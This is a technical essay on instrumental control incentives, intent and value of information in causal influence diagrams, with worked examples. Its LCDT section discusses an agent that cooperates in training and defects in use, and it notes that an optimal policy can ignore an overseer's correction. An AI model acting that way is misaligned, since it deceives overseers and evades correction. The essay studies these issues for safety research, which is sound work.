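|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | eat | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.2 | eat | 0.6 | 0 | E-optimal |
| 0.5 | sow | 1.5 | 0 (not an optimal policy) | A-optimal |

At exactly 1/3, eating and sowing are tied. The incentive is still only E-optimal, because eating the grain and ignoring any sown field remains one of the optimal policies.

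### A rule for a field that nobody sows

The ambiguity at 0.2 comes from the agent's rule for a sown field, which it never uses if it eats its grain. As in the lock example, expected utility at the start is the same whether the rule for an unreached state is foolish or sensible.

The single-decision definition counts only observations that occur with positive probability, but this does not exclude the foolish rule, because the condition applies to what the agent observes at the decision we are studying. At the first decision, the agent always sees a bare field. But the nested counterfactual supplies a sown field, so the calculation uses the agent's rule for a state that never occurs.

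Dynamic programming removes the ambiguity. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) presented it as a way to avoid comparing every possible sequence of decisions. He argued that it is enough to have a rule that gives the right decision for whatever state the process is currently in. His "principle of optimality" requires that, whatever the first state and decision, the remaining decisions be optimal for the resulting state.

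In the field problem, we start with the second decision and choose the best action in each state. A sown field is worth 3, because harvesting it is better than leaving it idle, and a bare field is worth 0. At the first decision, eating the grain is therefore worth 1 + γ × 0, and sowing it is worth 0 + γ × 3. At γ = 0.2 the agent still eats the grain, but its policy now includes harvesting a sown field, so the first decision has an incentive on the field of size 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Under policies of this type, that incentive is present whenever γ is above zero.

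Bellman stated his principle as a property of optimal policies, and in that form it can fail. At γ = 0.2, the policy of eating the grain and ignoring any sown field earns at least as much as any other, even though ignoring a sown field is not optimal when there is one. *An Informal Look at the Principle of Optimality* gives a similar counterexample, with a foolish action in a second-stage state that has probability zero. It notes that the principle holds under Hinderer's definition of optimality, but that this definition is weaker. It recommends relying on the optimality equations, which are the state-by-state calculation above.

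How we classify the incentive depends on how we define an optimal policy. Textbooks on reinforcement learning usually require an optimal policy to be at least as good as every other policy from every state, which rules out ignoring a sown field. Carey calls a policy optimal if it is best from the start. At γ = 0.2, the incentive is therefore present under all optimal policies by the textbook definition, but under only some by Carey's.

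The stricter requirement, that a policy choose optimally in every state, helps even when several policies meet it. Bellman points out that there may be many optimal policies but only one maximum value for each state. The policies that meet the requirement therefore all have the same continuation values, so the choice among them doesn't affect whether the first decision has an instrumental control incentive on the next state.

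Policies that meet the stricter requirement can still imply different incentives on variables that come after a later decision. On the lock with a visible first dial, copying that dial and always dialling 9 both meet the requirement, but they imply different incentives for the first decision on the second dial.

Mistakes can also remove the ambiguity, as they did in the lock example. If the agent sows by accident once in a hundred attempts, harvesting adds 0.01 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.006 to its expected utility, so ignoring a sown field is no longer optimal.

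### When the later choice follows other preferences

Working backwards is straightforward with a constant γ because the agent ranks later outcomes the same way at both steps. Benthall and Lujan review models in which the ranking can change. Robert Strotz showed in the 1950s that if the discount rate changes over time, a plan that is best today may no longer look best tomorrow, even if the agent has learned nothing new. David Laibson later studied a simple version in which people give extra weight to the present.

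Suppose the agent gives everything in the future half the weight of the present, however far away it is. Suppose also that the effort of harvesting counts as −4 at the second step and the harvest counts as 7 at the third, which again makes a net gain of 3. At the first step, sowing and harvesting is worth 0.5 × (7 − 4) = 1.5, more than the 1 from eating the grain. At the second step, the effort is in the present and counts in full, so harvesting is worth 0.5 × 7 − 4 = −0.5 and the agent leaves the field idle.

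An agent that foresees this will eat the grain. Its first decision carries no incentive on the field, because the agent expects no crop from either state of the field. We would have found an incentive of 1.5 if we had used the rule for the later decision that looks best at the first step. The continuation value has to be calculated using the rule the agent will actually follow. The two decisions now also have different utilities, so the problem is closer to a two-agent problem than to those Carey's definition covers.

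### Wanting the field and caring about it

At γ = 0.2, an agent that would harvest a sown field has an incentive on the field but eats the grain, which leaves the field bare. It would be odd to say that the agent ate the grain in order to keep the field bare. Intent concerns the reasons for a choice, so it distinguishes having an incentive on the field from acting in order to influence it.

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) test whether an agent intended to affect a set of variables. They fix those variables at the values the agent's chosen action gives them and ask whether another action would then be at least as good. If so, and if no smaller set of variables would give the same result, the agent intended to affect those variables.

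The test needs sets of variables because an agent can have more than one reason to act. In one example, Louis plants a bomb that will kill two people, and he wants both dead. If one death were certain anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other person. He loses his reason to act only when both deaths are certain. The test excludes side effects by requiring that no smaller set would suffice.

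The result also depends on which alternatives we consider. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a donor who values schools and clinics equally. One programme supports five schools and four clinics, and another supports two schools and five clinics. Overhead reduces the utility of each programme by 1. The donor chooses the first programme, which has a utility of 8. If the five schools were guaranteed, the second programme would have a utility of 9, so the test finds that the donor intended to affect only the schools. If the only alternative is to do nothing, guaranteeing just the schools or just the clinics would not change the donor's choice, but guaranteeing both would, so the test finds that the donor intended to affect both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore let the analyst choose the set of alternatives.

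In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) refine the test so that it applies to particular outcomes in particular circumstances. In their simplest example, Alice waters her plants. By this test, she intends to make them grow, because she would no longer want to water them if they were sure to grow anyway.

In another example, a recommendation algorithm earns utility when a user watches, but the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The algorithm intends the user to watch only in cases where its choice of content makes a difference. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's separate definition of intending a specific outcome can imply the opposite. If a sleeping user is the best result for the algorithm, then under their definition the algorithm intends only that result, although it can't bring it about.

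Under both accounts, intent depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a man who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man wanted his uncle dead but did not intend to kill him in this way.

Carey calls this form of intent additive, because it gives the alternative policy an effect that it lacks. Let π* be the chosen policy and π′ a worse one. There is additive intent to influence a variable if it belongs to a smallest set Z for which

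$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U_{Z_{\pi^*}}] \geq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U].$$

Carey adds a subtractive form, which takes the effect away from the chosen policy and asks whether that policy would then do no better than the alternative:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{Z_{\pi'}}] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U].$$

The subtractive form of intent is closer to an instrumental control incentive, since both start from the optimal policy and change a variable. But any change in expected utility is enough for an incentive, while subtractive intent requires utility to fall to the level of the alternative or below.

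We can apply both tests to the field, assuming that the agent would harvest it if sown.

| | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen action | sow: 1.5 | eat: 1 |
| Alternative | eat: 1 | sow: 0.6 |
| Alternative, with the field as the chosen action leaves it | 2.5 | 0 |
| Chosen action, with the field as the alternative leaves it | 0 | 1.6 |
| Incentive on the field | yes | yes |
| Additive intent | yes (2.5 ≥ 1.5) | no (0 < 1) |
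| Subtractive intent | yes (0 ≤ 1) | no (1.6 > 0.6) |

At 0.5, the agent sows to get a sown field, because if the field were guaranteed, it would eat the grain and still harvest. At 0.2, the agent eats the grain to get the meal. If it could have the meal and still sow, it would get 1.6 instead of 1.

When utility is the sum of a first reward and a later one, as here, both tests for intent depend on the direction of the effect, unlike the test for an incentive. The agent intends to influence the field if its chosen action gives the field a higher continuation value than the alternative does. The lecturer who moves a lecture online is in the same position as the agent at 0.2. Lower attendance is a downside of moving online, so the lecturer has an incentive on attendance but does not intend to reduce it.

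The two forms of intent can disagree when effects overlap. Suppose sowing brings a harvest of 3 and a grant of 1, the agent can use at most 3 in total, and the alternative brings nothing. If the harvest is guaranteed either way, the alternative is as good as sowing, so additive intent covers only the harvest. To make sowing as bad as the alternative, we have to remove both the harvest and the grant, so subtractive intent covers both. The grant adds nothing when the harvest succeeds, but it would matter if the harvest failed.

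These definitions are for a single decision, and Ward and colleagues leave problems with several decisions to future work. We avoided the difficulty by holding the rule for the later decision fixed. This matters at γ = 0.5 because, if the alternative were to eat the grain and also ignore any sown field, guaranteeing a sown field would not improve that alternative, and the field alone would no longer explain the choice.

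At γ = 0.2, the agent does not intend to influence the field under either later rule, although the incentive depends on the rule. But intent can also depend on the agent's rule for states it does not reach. If grazing a bare field gave a reward of 1, an agent that would ignore a sown field would have a second reason to eat the grain and would intend to keep the field bare, but an agent that would harvest a sown field would not. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) takes a different approach to intent over several steps, defining evidence of intentional behaviour directly for policies in a Markov decision process.

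### Inferring intent from behaviour

An observer may not know an agent's beliefs or utility. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural test in which we fix an outcome and see whether the agent acts differently. If we guarantee a sown field, the agent with γ = 0.5 switches from sowing to eating, and the agent with γ = 0.2 eats the grain as before. Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with their main definition if the agent stays optimal under every such change and switches policies only for a strict gain.

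They apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. Researchers had trained one system on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the system still went to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A system trained with coins in varied places did change course, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

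Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They instructed it to make a user say "banana". It stopped trying once the user had mentioned a banana, but continued when the user mentioned an apple. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey", as a means to its goal.

Another trial shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. A likely explanation is that the added sentence drew attention to what the text was about. Applied naively, though, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it stopped helping once the user knew how. The test is reliable only if the observer can guarantee the outcome without changing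 anything else that affects the system's behaviour.

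## A note left for a forgetful later self

Some variables matter only because the agent will look at them later. A shopping list, for example, is useful only through its effect on what its writer buys. A sown field, by contrast, produces the grain that the agent later decides to harvest.

Suppose an agent sees how a fair coin has landed and writes H or T on a note. Later it has forgotten the coin and must name the side that came up, seeing only the note. Utility is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the diagram, one path runs from the coin through the first decision, the note and the second decision to the utility node. Another arrow runs directly from the coin to the utility node.

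In one optimal policy, the agent writes H for heads and T for tails, then names the side written on the note. The only other optimal policy swaps the letters when writing the note and swaps them back when reading it. To be right every time, the agent needs a different letter for each side, and two letters allow only these two codes. If we keep the later rule from either policy and change only the note, the agent names the wrong side and utility falls from 1 to 0. The first decision therefore has an A-optimal incentive on the note.

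The incentive is not A-pre-optimal. If the later rule is to say "heads" regardless of the note, the agent is right half the time, whatever is marked on it.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes a general equivalence between decision problems with forgetting and the maximization of polynomials. The polynomial for the note is short. Let a and b be the probabilities of writing H after heads and after tails, and let p and q be the probabilities of saying "heads" after reading H and T. Then

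$$\mathbb{E}[U] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-b)(p-q).$$

The factor a − b measures how much the note depends on the coin, and p − q measures how much the guess depends on the note. Both factors are 1 under one code and −1 under the other. If both are 0, changing only one decision can't raise expected utility, just as when both digits on the lock are wrong. The first decision's incentive on the note has size |p − q|, because changing the mark changes the chance of a right answer by that amount. The earlier self therefore has a reason to care what it writes even if the later self follows the note only slightly more often than chance.

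### A later self that remembers the coin

If the agent still remembers the coin at the second decision, it can name the side without reading the note, and the note then has no effect. But it is also optimal to write the usual code and then name the side the note indicates. Under this policy, a wrong mark would still reduce utility by the full 1. The incentive is now E-optimal but not A-optimal.

Under the policy of trusting the note, the agent would foolishly say "tails" if it remembered heads and the note read T, though this never happens. The policy resembles the farmer's rule of ignoring a sown field. Requiring the best choice in every state excludes both rules. In the field problem, this makes the incentive appear under every remaining policy, but here it removes the incentive, because under every remaining policy the agent names the side of the coin from memory.

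If the agent's memory fails with small probability f, and the agent can tell when it has failed, every optimal policy relies on the note when that happens. The incentive is then A-optimal again, and a wrong mark lowers expected utility by at least f.

### A path through a decision that can ignore the variable

The path from the first decision through the note to utility is present whether or not the agent remembers the coin, so the path criterion gives the same answer in both cases. In a simpler diagram, the path is present but no model has an A-optimal incentive. Let the first decision D₁ affect X, let the second decision D₂ observe X, and let D₂ alone affect utility:

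$$D_1 \rightarrow X \rightarrow D_2 \rightarrow U.$$

Let u(d) be the expected utility when D₂ takes the value d, and let d\* be a choice with the highest u(d). Utility depends only on D₂ and a noise term independent of everything earlier, so X cannot change u(d). Any policy's expected utility is an average of u(d) over the choices it makes at D₂, so it cannot exceed u(d\*), and always choosing d\* is optimal. Under that policy D₂ doesn't respond to X, so changing X doesn't change utility for any setting of the noise. At least one optimal policy therefore has no incentive on X, so the incentive cannot be A-optimal.

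It can be E-optimal because another optimal policy may have D₂ copy X, just as the agent could copy the first dial on the lock.

The path criterion is therefore too permissive for A-optimal incentives. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, suggest a stricter condition for intentional influence. On at least one path from the decision through the variable to the outcome, every later decision must need to observe the variable just before it. In the diagram above, D₂ does not need to observe X.

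*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* gives a related rule. If every path from a variable to utility passes through one of the agent's own actions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative about something else. For the forgetful agent, that something else is the coin. In the diagram above, X carries no information about utility that the agent could use at D₂.

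The rule describes what an agent gains when it can plan both decisions together. Once we fix the rule for the later decision, the agent also has to write its note in the code that rule uses. A note in the reversed code is as informative as one in the usual code, but only a reader who knew about the reversal would always be right, and one who didn't would always be wrong. A note that always reads H is uninformative, and either reader would be right only half the time.

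### What an observation is worth

The value of information of an observation is the difference between the best expected utility the agent can achieve with it and the best it can achieve without it. If we write "X → D" for the problem in which decision D observes X, the value is

$$\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}^{X \to D}[U] - \max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}^{X \not\to D}[U].$$

An observation is material if this difference is above zero. For the forgetful agent, the note is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and Carey and colleagues obtain the same result in a problem with the same structure. The incentive on the note is twice as large, because a wrong note leads the agent to the wrong choice, whereas an agent with no note still guesses correctly half the time. If the agent remembers how the coin landed, the note is worth nothing.

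Knowing which observations are immaterial makes it easier to search for a good policy. With two choices and one observation that takes two values, an agent has four deterministic rules to consider, but only two if it can ignore the observation. Materiality also affects whether an agent will follow instructions. If an overseer's correction can reach a decision only through immaterial observations, some optimal policy ignores the correction.

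van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, show how to find out from a diagram alone whether an observation could be material. Their method removes information links one at a time. A link can go if the observation would add nothing about the utilities that the decision affects, given the agent's choice and its other observations. A graphical test called d-separation checks for this kind of independence by tracing the paths along which information could flow. Removing one link can make another removable, so the procedure continues until no more can go.

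Nilsson and Lauritzen had already proved that the removed links have no value and that the order of removal doesn't affect the result. Van Merwijk and colleagues prove the converse for links from chance variables. If such a link survives, observing the variable has positive value in some model that fits the diagram. This makes the criterion complete, meaning that it rules out value whenever the diagram alone is enough to do so.

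The proof requires a condition called solubility, or sufficient recall. The decisions must have an order in which the agent can find its best rule for each one without knowing which rules it followed earlier. An agent that remembers all its past observations and choices satisfies the condition, and so does one that forgets only what no longer matters.

The forgetful note-writer does not satisfy sufficient recall. The best response to an H depends on which code the earlier self used, and the best code depends on how the later self will read it. In Benthall and Lujan's terms, each decision strategically relies on the other. If the later self remembers the coin, sufficient recall is restored because the best answer no longer depends on the code. On the combination lock, observing the first dial before choosing the second digit has the same effect.

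### Turning over the right card

Proving that an observation can have value is harder with two decisions, because the agent may be able to make up at the later decision for what it lacked at the earlier one. Suppose the agent sees a coin at both decisions, and utility is 1 if it names the coin's side at the later one. Seeing the coin at the earlier decision then adds no value. Van Merwijk and colleagues solve this by giving the agent a second task at the later decision, which we can describe with cards.

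Two face-down cards, labelled "heads" and "tails", each have a random 0 or 1 on the other side. The agent sees the coin and turns over one card. Later, it sees the coin again, along with the face-up card, and must name a card and state its number. A correct number earns 1, and naming the card that matches the coin earns another 1.

If the agent turns over the matching card, it can earn 2 every time. If it cannot see the coin at the first decision, it turns over the wrong card half the time. In those cases it can still name the matching card and guess the number, which earns 1.5 on average. Its overall average is then 1.75, so seeing the coin at the first decision is worth 0.25, even though the later self sees the coin as well.

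The first decision also has an A-optimal incentive on which card is face up. If the wrong card were face up, the later self could not earn more than 1.5 on average, whatever rule it followed. Unlike the note, the card gives the later self information it could not have remembered.

The procedure for removing links also improves the path criterion. If the removals leave no path from a decision through X to utility, the decision has no A-optimal incentive on X. This is because the best policy that uses only the remaining links is also optimal in the original problem, and under that policy the decision cannot affect utility through X. The test correctly excludes the note when the agent remembers the coin, and X in the four-node diagram above. It does not establish whether a surviving path always allows an A-optimal incentive. van Merwijk and colleagues list instrumental control incentives among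 the concepts their tools might extend to.

The links need to be removed one at a time. Suppose the forgetful agent's note automatically produces two carbon copies, and the later self sees only the copies. Either copy is immaterial because the other is enough. Removing both links at once would wrongly suggest that the agent has no reason to care what it writes, because every optimal policy relies on the original through at least one copy.

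The criterion does not cover observations of the agent's own past decisions. Suppose two decisions jointly determine utility and the later one observes the earlier one. The removal procedure keeps this link, but the link never has any value because the agent can choose the best pair of decisions in advance. For example, someone who plans to dial 9 twice doesn't need to check what they dialled first.

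### When the agent forgets

No complete criterion is known yet for problems without sufficient recall. In 2020, Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim published a more powerful test, which can also identify past decisions that an agent can safely forget. Carey and colleagues studied whether all of the test's requirements are necessary. They prove that one is, in the following sense: if no observation in a diagram can meet that requirement, and the diagram passes the basic tests for a single decision, then every observation is material in some model. The note example falls into this class, which earlier criteria could not settle.

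A forgetful agent can send itself information by other routes, which is one difficulty in the proof. Suppose the coin now selects one of the two cards. The earlier self sees the coin and the selected card's number, and writes a 0 or a 1 on a note. The later self sees the coin and the note, and earns 1 if it names either card and gives that card's number correctly. If the earlier self writes down the selected card's number, the later self can always succeed by naming that card and giving the number on the note.

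If the later self could not see the coin, the best achievable average would be 0.75, because a single 0 or 1 cannot convey both the card and its number. Seeing the coin therefore raises the best average by 0.25. But if the note had room for two digits, the earlier self could write down both facts, and seeing the coin would not help. Carey and colleagues use this kind of limit on what a decision can convey to force the agent to rely on a particular observation.

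The limit doesn't always work. In some diagrams, the agent can spread a message over two other decisions so that only both together reveal it. The later self can then reconstruct information it should have had to observe. Carey and colleagues did not find a model that prevents this, and they leave the complete criterion open.

Game theorists have instead measured how much utility a player can lose by forgetting. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) divides the best utility a player could achieve with perfect memory by the best it can achieve without it. The paper distinguishes forgetting from never having known. In one of its examples, a forgetful player can earn 2/3. The player could earn 3/2 if it remembered everything it once knew, and 2 if it also saw the outcome of a chance event.

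They prove that when a single player plays optimally, all losses from forgetting come from chance in the environment and from absentmindedness, in which the player cannot tell whether it has already faced the same decision. The agent that writes the note is not absentminded, so it needs the note because of the coin toss. If it placed the coin itself, it could always choose heads and later say "heads" without a note.

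In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) ask for the largest factor by which additional information could increase expected utility under any non-negative payoffs. In one example, a buyer cannot tell whether a used car is good or bad, and both are equally likely. An inspection can at most double the buyer's expected gain. If the agent had no note, remembering the coin would likewise double its expected utility.

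For players with perfect recall, deciding whether full information could reach a given ratio is NP-complete. The same question about restoring a forgetful player's memory is harder, assuming two complexity classes that theorists believe to be different are in fact different. These ratios limit how much a player can lose by forgetting, but we can't tell from them which variable an agent would use to make up for it.

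*MemCredit* (2026) estimates the value of individual memories for AI agents that store notes about past experience, by removing a memory and comparing the agent's decisions with and without it. In 1,041 such interventions on 45 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulated household environment, a memory's value had almost no relation to how similar its content was to the current situation. The average value was 0.176 when the agent was in a failure state and 0.029 otherwise.

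This measure is close to materiality, but the value of information compares the best policies with and without an observation, whereas the experiment removes a memory without letting the agent adapt. If two memories are duplicates, removing one at a time can also give each a value of zero, as with the carbon copies.

### An agent that disregards its effect on later decisions

So far, the earlier self has known that the later one will read the note. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger proposed "lonely causal decision theory" (LCDT), under which the earlier self ignores this. Ordinary causal decision theory recommends the action whose effects have the highest expected utility. An LCDT agent does the same calculation, but first cuts the last arrow on every path from its decision to any other decision, including its own later ones. It then assumes that those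 decisions follow a fixed probability distribution, whatever it does now.

LCDT cuts the arrow from the note to the second decision. The agent then assumes that its later guess will be the same whatever it writes, so H and T seem equally good. It has no incentive to control the note, even if its later self will in fact rely on it. If it breaks the tie without regard to the coin, its later guess will be right only half the time. This loses 0.5, the full value of the note. If the agent remembers the coin, LCDT causes no loss, because the note was immaterial.

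An LCDT agent can still do some planning. In the field problem, LCDT cuts the arrow from the field to the decision to harvest, but keeps the arrow from the field to the reward. Suppose the agent assumes it will harvest with probability h. At γ = 0.5, sowing is then worth 1.5h, compared with 1 for eating the grain, so the agent sows if h exceeds 2/3. The post gives a similar example: an agent starts to build a factory because it expects its later self to continue the work.

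### The case for LCDT and the objections

Shimi and Hubinger wanted to prevent AI systems from deceiving people. Deception is hard to define, so they looked for a broader property that would exclude it. An agent that sees no way to influence anyone's decisions has no reason to mislead them.

They illustrate this with an agent that can cooperate or defect at each decision but cannot tell whether it is in training or in use. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the process, while cooperating earns nothing and lets the agent continue. Defecting in use earns 4. If there is one decision in training and one in use, always defecting earns 1, but defecting with probability 5/8 earns about 1.56 on average, because the agent sometimes cooperates in training and then defects in use. An LCDT agent assumes that it cannot affect the overseer's decision in training, so only the payoff in use matters to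 it, and it always defects. The designers can then see the problem during training and correct it.

The post also argues that an LCDT agent can keep an accurate model of the world, since it cuts the arrows only when it makes a decision, and that it would see no benefit in changing its own decision procedure. Shimi and Hubinger accept that such an agent couldn't even ask a person to open a door, because it would expect the request to have no effect. They therefore propose using it mainly to simulate other people or systems, which only requires predicting what they would do.

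LCDT depends on the model labelling every decision-maker correctly. If the model represents a person as a collection of physical parts, with no node marked as a decision, LCDT leaves the arrows to that person in place and gives no protection against deceiving them.

In the comments on the post, a critic asked what an LCDT agent would expect if it burned someone's kite. The agent has to assume that each of the person's possible actions is as likely as before, so it must expect them to go on flying a kite that no longer exists. Hubinger accepted this inconsistency, arguing that it arises only when the agent makes a decision and does not affect what the agent learns. Another commenter pointed out that the edited model would still produce a score for every action, though the scores might be strange.

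The same critic noted that an agent can control what a decision achieves without changing the decision. If it expects someone to press button A, it can swap the wires so that A does what B used to do. Shimi replied that the agent would have no reason to hide the swap, because it would not expect an observer to react. This makes the swap easier to detect but does not prevent it.

An LCDT agent might also delete itself to free up disk space, since it assumes its later decisions will be the same either way. Hubinger answered that it would do so in training too, where the designers could see and correct it. He presented LCDT as a way to build an agent that doesn't deceive, rather than one that already has the right goals.

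Another objection concerns hard problems, which an agent usually solves in several steps, working out intermediate results and using them later. If each step counts as a decision, every intermediate result is a note to a later self, and an LCDT agent sees no point in writing it. One commenter argued that an agent that expects to do nothing after the current step would not think a problem through, while one that expects to continue as usual could return to long-term planning. Shimi agreed that this is a problem if the agent has to solve long tasks directly, but thought that it could still reason in depth when simulating another system. But such a simulation may contain parts that count as agents, and an LCDT agent would then misjudge the effect of any adjustment that works through them.

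## A Q-learner described in two ways

Under LCDT, the effects an agent ignores depend on which nodes the modeller labels as decisions. An instrumental control incentive can also depend on labels, especially on which node the modeller treats as utility. Carey illustrates this with an example from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in which two reasonable diagrams of the same learning system lead to opposite answers.

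### Learning a table of estimates

The system uses Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning. For each state s and action a, the learner stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward that will follow if it takes that action and then acts well. A value function rates states, whereas Q rates actions. After each step, the learner moves its estimate part of the way towards the reward r it has just received plus the discounted value of the best-looking action in the next state s′:

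$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big].$$

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the move. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another to learn more about it.

Suppose the learner always starts in the same state and takes only one action. Action 1 leads to a good state with probability 0.8, and action 0 does so with probability 0.2. The reward is 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one. There is no later action, so each estimate in the table approaches the average reward for its action, which is 0.8 for action 1 and 0.2 for action 0. After enough trials, the learner takes action 1.

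One way to draw this system is with the reward as the utility node, so the path runs from the action through the next state to the reward. If the next state alone responded as though the learner had taken action 0, expected utility would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. The learner therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the next state.

We could also say that the learner picks the action with the highest estimate in its table, which makes the estimate the utility node. An arrow runs directly from the action to the estimate. The action still affects the next state and the reward, but neither lies on a path to utility. Changing the next state alone still lowers the average reward to 0.2, but the estimate remains 0.8 because the learner reads it from the table before the next state occurs. Under this description, the learner therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the next state,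 although the physical system is the same.

| | Utility is the reward | Utility is the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of action 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The same, with the next state as under action 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Instrumental control incentive on the next state | yes | no |

The estimate diagram even has an advantage early in training. Suppose the learner has tried each action once and recorded the results. The probability that action 1 failed and action 0 succeeded is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. In that case, the table contains 0 for action 1 and 1 for action 0, so the learner prefers action 0, which is optimal for the estimate but not for the reward. However, the diagram does not explain why a trained table contains 0.8 and 0.2. Carey warns that although the effect on the next state looks like a side effect in this diagram, it may still be finely tuned to the reward.

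### Impact incentives

A different concept gives the same answer for both diagrams. An impact incentive on a variable X is present if every optimal policy moves X away from where a chosen baseline policy would have left it. Carey's definition uses a distance δ between values of X and a threshold c above zero. For every optimal policy π, and with π′ as the baseline, it requires

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(X_{\pi}, X_{\pi'})\big] > c.$$

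Let the baseline be to take action 0 every time, and let the distance between two policies be 1 if they lead to different states and 0 otherwise. Suppose that whenever action 0 would lead to the good state, action 1 would too. The two actions then lead to different states with probability 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Action 1 is the only optimal choice whether utility is the reward or the trained estimate, so the expected distance is 0.6 in both diagrams. With any threshold below 0.6, both diagrams therefore have an impact incentive.

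The test on a diagram is looser than the path criterion. A diagram allows an impact incentive on X if it has directed paths from the decision to both X and a utility node. These paths can be entirely separate, as in the estimate diagram. If the decision cannot affect X, every policy leaves X the same and the distance is zero. If the decision cannot affect utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, whose distance from itself is zero. When both paths exist, we can build a model with the incentive by copying the decision along each path.

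The result depends on the baseline. For example, the trained learner has no impact relative to a policy of always taking action 1. The expected distance also depends on how the random results of the two actions are related. If separate coin tosses determined them, the resulting states would differ with probability 0.68 instead of 0.6, and we could not learn from any number of trials which figure was right. Carey suggests avoiding this problem by comparing the probabilities of the states under each policy, which experiments can measure. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is about 0.83 here whichever way the results are related.

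Some designers have proposed subtracting a penalty for impact from an agent's utility. Carey points out that this gives the agent an instrumental control incentive on the penalized variable, since the variable's distance from the baseline now affects utility. Suppose utility is the estimate minus half that distance. Action 1 is then worth 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and remains the best choice. If only the next state responded as though the learner had taken action 0, the penalty would disappear and utility would rise to 0.8. The learner therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the next state even in the estimate diagram.

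Impact incentives include side effects, so they don't show whether the learner's influence on a variable affects its reward. Suppose action 1 also runs a motor that warms the room. The learner then has an impact incentive on the room's temperature as well as on the next state, though only the next state affects its reward.

### An actor and a critic

Actor-critic systems divide the learner's work into two parts. The critic estimates the reward for each action, and the actor uses those estimates to choose an action. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) models the two parts as separate agents. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action. The critic's utility is minus the squared difference between that estimate and the reward, so the critic does best when its estimates are accurate.

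With our numbers, the critic learns estimates of 0.2 for action 0 and 0.8 for action 1, so the actor takes action 1. The actor affects the next state, but its utility comes directly from the critic's table. The critic's utility depends on the next state because the reward does. If the state responded as though the actor had taken action 0, the critic's average squared error would rise from 0.16 to 0.52. But the critic's estimates have no effect on the state in the diagram. So neither agent has an instrumental control incentive on the state under the single-decision test.

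Yet the actor chooses exactly as an agent would if it were trying to reach the good state. Everitt and colleagues use the example to show why incentive analysis has to be extended to several agents. Christiano had raised the problem privately in 2019, with a diagram in which the critic was the only agent. Kenton and colleagues consider that diagram wrong because it treats the actor as part of the environment, but correcting it does not produce the missing incentive. They conclude that a definition for several agents would have to capture the combined influence of the actor and critic.

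The single-decision test keeps the critic's table fixed while it examines the actor. Whatever numbers the table contains, changing the state does not change the actor's utility. Trying every possible rule for the critic, as Carey does for an agent's other decisions, would therefore not reveal an incentive either. Whether there is an incentive depends on how the table came to contain those numbers.

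### Before training and after it

Suppose someone swaps the effects of the two actions, so that action 1 leads to the good state with probability 0.2 and action 0 with probability 0.8. If they do this after training and the table no longer changes, the actor still takes action 1, and the average reward falls from 0.8 to 0.2. If they do it before training, the critic learns 0.8 for action 0 and 0.2 for action 1. The actor then takes action 0, and the average reward is 0.8.

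The Q-learner behaves in the same way. In both systems, training stores information about the environment in the table, and the table determines the action. The nested counterfactual in the single-decision test changes the state after training, so it shows no effect on the estimate, even though the learner would have chosen differently in a different environment.

If the system keeps learning while in use, how long the change lasts matters more than when it happens. The learner cannot respond within the trial to a change that affects only that trial, but it can adapt to a lasting change if it still tries both actions now and then.

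The same experiment gives a different result for the temperature of the room. If we rewire the motor before training so that action 0 warms the room instead, the learner still takes action 1. It adapts to changes in how its actions affect the state, but not the temperature. Kenton and colleagues propose this kind of adaptation as a test for goal-directed influence.

### Finding decisions by what adapts

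"Discovering Agents" uses the same idea to define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat by itself is not an agent either, because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room if the heater began to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. Similarly, a reinforcement learning system usually counts as an agent if we include its training, but not if we consider only the fixed policy that training produces.

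To make the definition precise, Kenton and colleagues pair every variable with a mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of a decision is its decision rule. An experimenter holds all the mechanisms but two fixed, changes one of those two, and checks whether the other responds. If it does, the experimenter draws an arrow between them.

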